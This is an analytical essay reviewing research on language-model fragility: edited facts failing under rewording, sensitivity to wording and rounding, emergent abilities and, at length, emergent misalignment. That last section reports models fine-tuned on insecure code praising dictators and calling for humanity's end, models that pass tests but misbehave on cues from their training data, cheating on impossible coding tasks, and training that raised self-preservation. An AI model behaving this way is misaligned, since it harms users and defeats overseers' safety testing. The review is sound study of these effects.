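If an edit overrides a fact without replacing it, the model may give the old fact, or something else other than the new one, when someone words the question differently. Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to answer "1904" to a question about Martha Neumark's date of birth. When they prompted the edited model with "Martha Neumark was born on", it continued with a date in 1869. About 70% of facts edited in question form failed this test. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 XL was trained to continue text rather than answer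 questions, since facts edited as unfinished sentences survive rewording much better. Either way, a correct answer to one prompt does not show that the model will give the new answer when the prompt is reworded.

Understanding what an edit does to the rest of the model still helped a great deal, mostly more than other kinds of understanding. Researchers stopped the sudden collapses by working out what happens when two keys differ, and slowed the gradual decline by noticing that the edited layers were outweighing the others. The failed attempt to train only OLMo-1B's "super weights" suggested that knowing a part matters is not enough to change it successfully. An engineer also needs to know what else depends on that part, which causal tracing of a single fact does not measure.

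## Does sensitivity to wording and rounding show the same weakness?

A model can also give a different answer when its weights stay the same, because the prompt was reworded or the computer rounded differently. The new answer isn't necessarily worse, though people often cite both kinds of sensitivity as further signs of fragility. For example, a model that writes "sales rose sharply" one day and "sales increased a lot" the next is sensitive to some change but hasn't failed.

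Studies of this kind may count changed texts, changed answers or lost accuracy, and the three can differ widely. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in both formats only 26% of the time, but the two programs either both worked or both failed 97.6% of the time. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, for example if a new wording turns seven right answers wrong and seven wrong answers right.

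### Names, numbers and playing cards

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, gave three models 677 school maths problems and a reworded version of each. About half of the reworded versions changed the characters' names, and the rest changed how numbers were written, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". A flip means the model solved the original but not the reworded version.

| Model | All flips | New names | New number formats |
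|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These figures leave out answers that went from wrong to right, so they do not generally show how far accuracy fell. But Mistral-7B's accuracy must have fallen a lot when number formats changed, since it solved at least 63% of those original problems and at most 37% of the reworded versions. That is a surprisingly large effect for replacing a dollar sign with the word "dollars", and some of it could come from the scoring. The models had to put their answer after a marker, and a problem about "5 dollars" might lead a model to write "18 dollars" when the scoring requires "18".

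In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) used much easier questions, such as whether the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry} contains "apple". They combined 22 sets with different orderings and 2,880 phrasings, and gave each of seven models all 8.7 million resulting prompts. Accuracy ranged from 94.7% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. The smallest model made more than half of the errors.

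Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) does not contain "East", but got the question wrong when the same items were reordered as (Hearts, Spades, Clubs). Most of the models were also more likely to report a missing item as present if it came from the same set as the listed items. Llama-3.1-8B made this mistake 1.5% of the time when the missing item was from the same set and 0.6% of the time when it was from a different set.

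Hergert and colleagues call the performance "consistently brittle", partly because the share of questions whose answer depends on the order is well above the error rate. But scattered mistakes would also produce that gap. If a model has a 1% chance of error each time, about 21% of questions asked in 24 different orders will get at least one wrong answer. The measured share was only a few percent, so the mistakes probably cluster on certain questions. This is a real flaw, since a one-line program would make no mistakes, but the best model was wrong about once in 900 questions.

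### How much of it is scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that rigid scoring had produced much of the reported sensitivity to wording. Some scoring methods compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and others search its reply for a set pattern. Both can mark a correct answer wrong if the model gives it in an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions, and scored the replies both with the usual methods and by asking another language model whether each reply matched the correct answer.

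With the usual rules, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the judged range as 17 points, but 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so 1.7 seems more likely.)

The ranking of the models also became more stable. In the table, 1 means that every wording ranked the models in the same order.

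| Test | Usual rules | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The rules for MATH could recognise equivalent expressions, and they did as well as the judge. This supports the view that bad rules exaggerated the problem, rather than the use of rules in general.

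The result is convincing for scores and rankings but less so for single answers. When people marked a sample of the replies, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings, and only 52% did on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues read the 73% as a sign of stability, but it also means that for about a quarter of the questions, at least one wording changed whether the model was right. However, if each of the 12 wordings had just an independent 2.6% chance of producing an odd verdict, about a quarter of the questions would still be affected.

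### Frontier models

Most of these models are small by current standards. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included two leading commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and tested them on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the six sets.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
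|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and similar | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around it | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Picking the worst of several changes exaggerates the loss. If three paraphrases made no real difference and scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the worst of the three would still average about 0.8 points below the original. Claude's 0.4-point loss is therefore no evidence that paraphrasing hurt it, but the losses from typos look real in every model.

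Romanou and colleagues also report that rewording can account for up to half of the variation in a model's results. This share doesn't measure how often the model fails. If a model got every question right in 49 of 50 wordings, rewording would account for 100% of the variation in its results, but the model would be wrong only 2% of the time.

Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its normal settings. The results show that typos still hurt models far more capable than those Han and colleagues tested, but they don't show that today's best models are equally sensitive.

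### Asking the same question twice

To measure the effect of a new wording, we also need to know how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same. Han and colleagues report no such control, and Hergert and colleagues ran each prompt only once on each model. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their single runs cannot separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. They expected this to make the replies repeatable, but replies often still vary under greedy decoding.

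Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, changed only the other prompts processed in the same batch. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B changed 2.3% of its answers to school maths problems from the collection that Han and colleagues used. The set-ups differ, but with a baseline of about 2%, most of the 28.8% flip rate is probably due to the wording.

The baseline can be much higher. Three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, changed 10.2%, 21.5% and 19.9% of their answers when only the batch changed. If 20% of one of these models' answers changed after the questions were reworded, the wording might have had no effect. Nearly all the changes came from problems where a model reached the experiment's length limit. Among 477 pairs of answers that finished within the limit, none changed. In a later run with a higher limit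 and some other altered settings, one of the models still changed 17.2% of its answers.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, recommend a stricter test, which compares an edit's effect with that of another edit of similar size that should not matter. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the swap provides almost no evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. They also reanalysed an earlier study of how patients' demographics and writing style affect medical advice, and found that only 5 of 120 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The same method did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

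The 14% matters more to the question of fragility than the difference between the two edits. But the comparison didn't include repeats of the medical questions without edits, so we can't tell how much of the 14% the edits caused.

### How rounding changes a text

A model can give different answers to the same question because computers round numbers. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps so few digits that the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, where the total depends on the order. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

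Chips split the long sums behind each activation into blocks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the size of the batch of requests. The reply to a question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab described this in September 2025 on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*. Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that varying load is the main reason nearly all such services give varying replies. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different texts, and that all 1,000 outputs matched once the calculations no longer depended on the batch.

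With greedy decoding, a rounding error changes the text only if it changes which token is most probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore chose a different word in each run and then continued from a different text.

Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on 12 combinations of chips and batch sizes. On 500 maths problems, with 16-bit numbers (BF16), more than 90% of the texts differed between set-ups, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only about one percentage point. With 32-bit numbers, 2.2% of the texts differed. The paper's headline figure, a 9% variation in accuracy, comes from a 30-problem competition, where nine percentage points is fewer than three problems. The variation in answer length on those problems was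 more serious, with a typical standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

Du and colleagues found that the size of the rounding error inside the model did not determine which texts changed. When they ran TinyLlama on 100 maths problems in BF16 and another 16-bit format, its texts differed on 59. In 30 of those, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts first differed. Where the texts agreed, the gap between the top two tokens' scores was typically about 5.9. For Qwen2.5-3B, though, switching formats changed whether the final answer was right on 19% of the maths problems.

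### Is this chaos?

*Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a philosophy preprint, attributes the unpredictability to rounding noise that the "chaotic dynamics" of deep networks amplify. Chaos has a stricter meaning in mathematics. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle, and two nearly identical starting states separate exponentially:

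d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

Here d is the distance between the states after t steps, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If λ is 0.3, a difference of one part in 10 billion grows to full size in about 77 steps. Making the starting difference 1,000 times smaller delays this by only 23 steps.

Jones found chaos of this kind in language models, but not in ordinary text generation. In these experiments, the model's next input was the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, rather than a single chosen token, so small differences could carry over from step to step. In models with up to 72 billion parameters, this loop either repeated itself or became chaotic, depending on the settings. In the smallest model, changing only the batch altered the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops and 7 out of 192 repeating ones.

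When a model generates text normally, choosing a token removes small differences from what the model reads next. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered the vectors of a prompt and compared the run with one from the original prompt. In about 90% of cases, the two runs produced the same tokens for a while, then diverged abruptly when one token differed. When they limited how far back the model could look, some runs never diverged, because the altered prompt was out of range before any token changed. Jaca and colleagues see signatures of chaos in these results, but accept that the abrupt jumps prevent a robust estimate of the exponent.

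The results of Yuan and colleagues also fit strict chaos poorly. The 32-bit format is about 65,000 times as precise as BF16. With an exponent of 0.3, the extra precision would delay the separation by only about 37 tokens, which hardly matters in an answer of several thousand. But in their experiments, it prevented nearly all of the differences. A far smaller exponent could explain this. A simpler possible explanation is that rounding matters only when the top candidate tokens are nearly tied, and finer rounding changes the outcome of fewer near-ties.

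Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found that most tiny changes to an input had no effect on the final activations, while a few made them jump. They use the word "chaotic" for the range in which rounding dominates. But on ordinary prompts the top token's lead hardly changed. They got erratic token choices by starting from an input where two tokens were almost tied.

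As in a chaotic system, nobody can predict the exact text of a long answer from a slightly inaccurate calculation, because the model keeps building on its own output. But an unpredictable answer can still be correct. Jones found that Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate at multiplication on prompts whose loops were chaotic, but the gap disappeared after accounting for the problems' difficulty.

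### A shared last step

Changes to weights, wording and rounding all alter a model's activations, and therefore the scores of the tokens it might produce next. If this leads to a different token, all the text after it can change. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analyses rewording with a Taylor expansion, the kind of approximation behind the curvature argument about weights. The limit on the change in output is how steeply the output responds multiplied by how far the input moves. This method works for any smooth function, so its use for both weights and wording is not evidence of a common weakness.

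Sensitivity to wording and rounding is quite different from sensitivity to removing a critical weight. When rounding changes the output, it is usually because the model rated two tokens almost equally. Removing the critical weight from Llama-7B ruins even predictions where the model clearly favored one token. Rewording can do more harm than rounding, but the model still writes coherently and can still solve other problems.

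Han and colleagues also tried to find where in the models rewording causes failures. They took 60 failed problems per model and, one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the changed words with those from the original wording. This restored the right answer for 43 problems in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B both collapse when they lose critical weights, so models that share that weakness can still fail in different ways when the wording changes.

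If the three problems had one cause, a remedy for one should help with the others. 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminates the differences due to rounding, but there is no obvious reason it would help a model cope with typos. Leaving a critical weight unrounded would probably not help with "5 dollars" either. On this evidence, the three problems have little in common beyond their name and their last step. A direct test would be to measure across many models whether the ones most sensitive to wording are also the easiest to ruin by removing a few weights, but none of these studies did that.

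## What do unexplained emergent effects show?

Larger models sometimes gain abilities that smaller ones lacked, and training a model on one narrow subject sometimes changes its behavior on unrelated ones. Researchers call both effects emergent. Neither involves damaging a working part of the model, but both surprised the people who found them. If developers cannot foresee what more training will do to a model, they may not be able to control it either.

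### Abilities that appear with scale

In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability of a language model as one that small models lack and large models have, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from small models' results. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

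Part of this jump comes from the uneven spacing of the model sizes. The 13-billion-parameter model is about twice the size of the smallest one, but the largest is more than 13 times the size of the 13-billion model, which is nearly four doublings. Accuracy therefore rose by about 6 points per doubling between the first two models and about 19 points per doubling between the last two. The gain per doubling still increased, but much less sharply than it appears from the three scores alone.

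The scoring rule can make gradual improvement look sudden. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some of the sudden jumps become gradual when researchers use a more continuous score, such as one that gives partial credit. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%.

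| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 80% seems to learn almost nothing at first and then to acquire the ability all at once.

The same arithmetic, applied in reverse to the addition scores, gives the share of digits each model got right. If every answer had four digits and the errors were independent, the three models would have got about 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right. That is a gain of 19 points per doubling at first and 11 later, so the speed-up disappears. Real errors are not independent, since one forgotten carry can spoil several digits, but the example shows that the raw scores are weak evidence about whether anything sudden happened inside the models.

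Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers doubt whether all-or-nothing scoring explains every jump. Some think the new abilities appear because larger models are better at learning from examples in the prompt and at following instructions. The gradual score also matters more to developers than to users. Developers can extrapolate it to estimate when a model will become useful, but a user who needs the right sum has no use for three correct digits out of four. Removing layers from models produced the same pattern in reverse, with accuracy collapsing at a threshold while the loss rose smoothly.

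Chance also affects whether a model learns a task. A number called the random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Among runs that differ only in their seed, some can learn a task while others fail. As a made-up example, suppose a run scores 90% if it learns to carry digits and 5% if it doesn't, and the chance of learning this rises steadily from 10% in the smallest models to 90% in the largest. Averaged over many runs, accuracy rises steadily from 13.5% to 81.5%. But large models are expensive, so developers usually train only one of each size. They might see scores of 5%, 5% and 90% and conclude that the ability appears at a particular size. With enough runs, they could forecast the chance of success, but not the result of the next run.

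*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an extreme case of sensitivity at the start of training. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single initial weight by about one ten-billionth could have the same effect as replacing all the initial weights with new random ones. Havlík compares this to the butterfly effect in weather, which is reasonable for training because every step builds on the one before. The change leads to a different network, but not necessarily a worse one. The finding also does not carry over to finished models. Rounding changes nearly every weight in a finished model by far more than one ten-billionth, usually with little loss of performance.

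### A stricter definition of emergence

Krakauer and colleagues call a property emergent only if it permits a new and shorter description that still predicts what the system will do, as fluid dynamics does for water. They think surprise and sudden jumps are the wrong test for emergence.

They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more parts reorganises the system.
- The system changes state abruptly, in a way that calls for a new description.
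- The system uses compressed internal representations.
- It finds a new set of building blocks to encode regularities.
- It can reuse what it learned on one task to do another.

An abrupt gain in accuracy does not by itself show emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call its sudden success emergent.

Krakauer and colleagues consider a possible example of emergence in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, a much shorter description of the game than thousands of activations. However, another study described the representation as closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the model uses it to predict moves. They consider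 the case for emergence in language models incomplete.

The two definitions have opposite implications for control. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if people failed to predict it. Under the stricter definition, emergence makes a system easier to predict and change, because people can work with a few large-scale quantities instead of billions of weights. If a model's honesty were emergent in this sense, an engineer could measure and adjust it without knowing what each neuron does. So calling something emergent doesn't by itself show that a model is fragile or impossible to understand.

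Havlík disagrees, arguing that models have genuinely emergent abilities because nobody can derive those abilities from the activity of individual neurons. Like the argument from irreducibility, this shows at most that one method of prediction fails, and coarser predictions may still be possible.

### Harmful answers from insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an unexpected effect of fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a programming task and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for the end of humanity. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or with what a model's developers intended.

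Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. The 6% figure is probably the better guide to how common the behaviour was, because the eight questions were selected. Another language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was both clearly harmful and coherent.

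The most informative control used the same flawed code but changed the request so that the user wanted it for a security course. The harmful answers largely disappeared, so the code alone could not explain the effect, and its apparent purpose seemed to matter.

The result of that control now looks less clear-cut. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), some of the original researchers trained a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the security-course version. It passed the standard questions but gave harmful answers when the questions contained cues from its training data. When Nadaf trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the security-course version led to harmful answers slightly more often (4.5–8.0%) than the plain insecure code did (1.8–5.2%).

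The broader effect has held up better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced it with insecure code and with bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Models trained on correct answers in the same areas did not become misaligned. Reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, had a similar effect when the grader rewarded bad answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something already present in the model.

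Models differ enormously in how much they change. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of data known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the subject of the training. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, its shift is

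(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5, because the rate got worse by 40 points out of a possible 80. The table gives the average over all behaviours and training sets.

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

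Size does not explain why some models changed more than others. The two newest models changed least, which would be encouraging if better training were the reason. But the fine-tuning method could alter the attention parts of only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, so its near-zero result may be due more to the method than to the model. Ministral, which changed most, also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its worse behaviour may be incompetence. Each combination of model and data had only one training run, so the random seed could also have affected the ranking.

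Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but it increased discrimination. A developer who used only those questions would have concluded that nothing had changed. In 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

The training changed these models' behaviour but did not break most of them. Six of the eight stayed within 1.7 points of their original scores on tests of ability, although the share of coherent answers fell in every model, by up to 27 points. The change to the weights was not always large. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues that produced the effect with a rank-one change to a single weight matrix, the same mathematical form as a ROME edit. The effect is surprising because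 training on one subject changes behaviour on subjects far from it.

### A few directions inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations. They compared how active each of its 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. Then they strengthened or weakened these features one at a time and found ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

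The strongest feature is called the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models led to fewer of them. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm and satire, which makes some sense because sarcastic characters are among the few in ordinary text who confidently give terrible advice.

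This suggests a fairly simple mechanism. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely, and one easy change is to strengthen a character who already gives it. But that character has other habits too, so the model also becomes worse on subjects that weren't in the examples.

The feature also gave early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the ordinary tests still detected no misalignment. Sparse autoencoders capture too little of a model to explain it completely, but here they captured enough to identify a useful control.

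Nadaf found related structure in a Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing them as cautious. The differences in the model's activations lay mostly along a few directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The experiment shows that this kind of training depends on those directions, but not that anyone can separate the broad effect from the narrow behaviour.

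*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention head locations were also the same in every fine-tuned model it compared.

The directions are not always the same, though. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different data. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. Applying the same repair to every model could therefore make some of them worse.

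### Easily lost, or bound together?

Small amounts of further training can weaken a model's safety training, even when nobody intends it. Emergent misalignment can be read as another case of this, in which good conduct is a thin layer added late in training and almost any disturbance wears it away. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes this view, describing narrow fine-tuning as eroding earlier alignment.

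On the other reading, a model's traits are bound together, so that training one of them pulls the rest along. This can happen in either direction, and if it does, good training should spread as well as bad. The two readings predict different results:

| Experiment | If good conduct is easily lost | If traits are bound together |
|---|---|---|
| Train on correct advice in one subject | Some broad harm | No broad harm |
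| Train a model without safety training on bad advice | Little left to lose | Broad harm |
| Reward good conduct in one subject | Mostly local improvement | Broad improvement |
| Train on nothing in particular | Return towards an earlier state | Little change |

Wang and colleagues' correct-advice models support the idea of bound traits, and so does their experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the normal version. It had some good conduct to lose, since it scored only 7% on their misalignment measure at the start, but a loss of safety training cannot explain the change. With reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it, so safety training does seem to offer some protection there.

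*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) is the best test of whether good conduct spreads. It compares two models that received the same reinforcement learning except for 5% of the data. For one model, that 5% consisted of conversations about health, with rewards for good conduct such as honesty and caution. This model did better than the other on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average score across the tests was 11.3 points higher. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the other model.

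In a related experiment with conversations on many subjects, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good conduct. The improvement disappeared, so it had come from the rewards and not from the conversations themselves. The model rewarded for good conduct refused more often on the alignment tests (23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model given only the standard training). But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests among questions that both models answered, so refusals do not explain the improvement.

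They also tried to undo the result by training on bad medical advice. On a set of general alignment questions, the model rewarded for good conduct then scored 0.07 lower, while a comparison model scored 0.46 lower. The comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the smaller drop could be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than to the rewards for good conduct.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, found a similar effect in a much smaller model. They took a version of Mistral-7B trained only to be helpful and trained it further on safety examples about either harassment or illegal acts. The model then responded better to kinds of harmful request that they had filtered out of the training data. This is weaker evidence because the trained and tested behaviours are similar. Learning to decline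 one kind of harmful request could easily help a model decline another without any general change of character.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both readings in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They pushed three models towards each of 24 traits in turn, from agreeableness to power-seeking, and measured how the other traits changed. The typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half of the variation, and the same clusters appeared in all three models. Traits are evidently linked to some extent, but the clusters don't account for the other half of the variation.

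Some clusters mix good traits with bad ones. Training a model to be more cooperative also made it more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests. If good traits always increased together, this training should have made it safer. Training a model to claim that it was sentient made it more inclined towards self-preservation.

Their evidence that good conduct is easily lost comes from one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B. Whatever trait they targeted, this model tended to change in the same ways, for example by showing less concern for the user. These shared changes correlated strongly (0.88) with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, the version before assistant training. Part of the match reflects a general pull towards the middle of the scale, but the correlation was still 0.72 after allowing for that. Training on deliberately neutral examples pushed the model the same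 way, though less strongly. Nadaf's first training step offers similar evidence, since ordinary chat shifted the model's probabilities towards harmful answers slightly more than insecure code did.

Li and colleagues think talk of character is misleading and that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's activations on each test question with its average activations on the training prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training prompts by this measure. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. They found no such pattern in models that were only told to act as an evil character. Rewriting the examples in a different format, such as code instead of advice, roughly halved the effect.

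The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues grouped up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer that worked best. The figure is also more consistent with bound traits than they suggest, since a trait can spread from one subject to another and still be strongest near the subject where the model learned it.

On balance, the results favour the view that traits are loosely linked. If good conduct were merely easy to lose, we would not expect rewarding it in conversations about health to reduce cheating in programming. But good conduct is also lost, at least in Qwen3.5-9B, and the links between traits do not follow neat moral lines.

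### Does the damage reverse?

If a harmful fine-tune mostly strengthens an existing character, a little good training might weaken that character again. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code (200 according to a summary table in the paper). Misalignment fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although health is unrelated to the code that caused the problem.

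Recovery may not always be so quick. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. This result comes from one model and does not show that length explains GPT-4o's recovery.

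Dubiński and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that training on good examples hides the problem. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests and still give harmful answers when a question resembled the insecure training data. They had evidently learned to behave differently in different contexts. This counts against the simplest version of the character account, in which a model has one character at a time.

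### Unexplained and unexplainable

A surprising experiment can reveal an effect that nobody has explained yet, but showing that nobody ever could explain it requires a separate argument. Schaeffer and colleagues traced some of the jumps in ability to how the tests were scored within about a year. By June 2025, Wang and colleagues had found features that control emergent misalignment. In model editing, a supposed butterfly effect turned out to come mainly from two mismatched vectors in the code.

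Some of what people now know would even have let them predict these effects. Li and colleagues measured their distances in the model before its harmful training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well it would behave afterwards on particular questions.

Domingues and colleagues point out that it is still unclear why narrow training has such wide effects, and that nobody has been able to test the competing explanations against each other because they rest on different models, data and training methods. Researchers also can't yet explain in advance why one model changes hundreds of times as much as another.

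Explaining an effect afterwards is also easier than forecasting it. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the side effects of each fine-tune from a description of the experiment. The correlation between its forecasts and the results was at most about 0.35. Assuming that a model would change in the same way as other models given the same training raised the correlation to 0.71. For now, developers can learn more about what a fine-tune will do by trying it on another model than by reasoning about it. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, and Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that those tests should include questions that resemble the training data.

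## What must a claim of fragility demonstrate?

Researchers have made models fail by removing weights, editing facts, rewording questions and training them on bad advice. Such a failure is stronger evidence that a model is fragile if a dependable system would rarely fail the same test.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of fragility after a result = odds before × (chance of the result if fragile) / (chance of the result if dependable)

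The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the system is fragile, divided by its probability if the system is dependable. Suppose 95% of dependable systems contain one part whose loss is fatal. Even if every fragile system contains one too, the ratio is only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Someone who thought a system was 50% likely to be fragile should move to about 51% after finding such a part.

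The 95% is assumed, but a high figure seems reasonable. A car has one engine, a person has one heart, and the chip that Jonas and Kording studied has 1,560 transistors that each stopped all three games when disabled. Finding a fatal part in more systems would add little evidence. If ten independent systems all had one, the ratio would still be at most 1/0.95¹⁰, or 1.67, and language models with similar designs are not independent.

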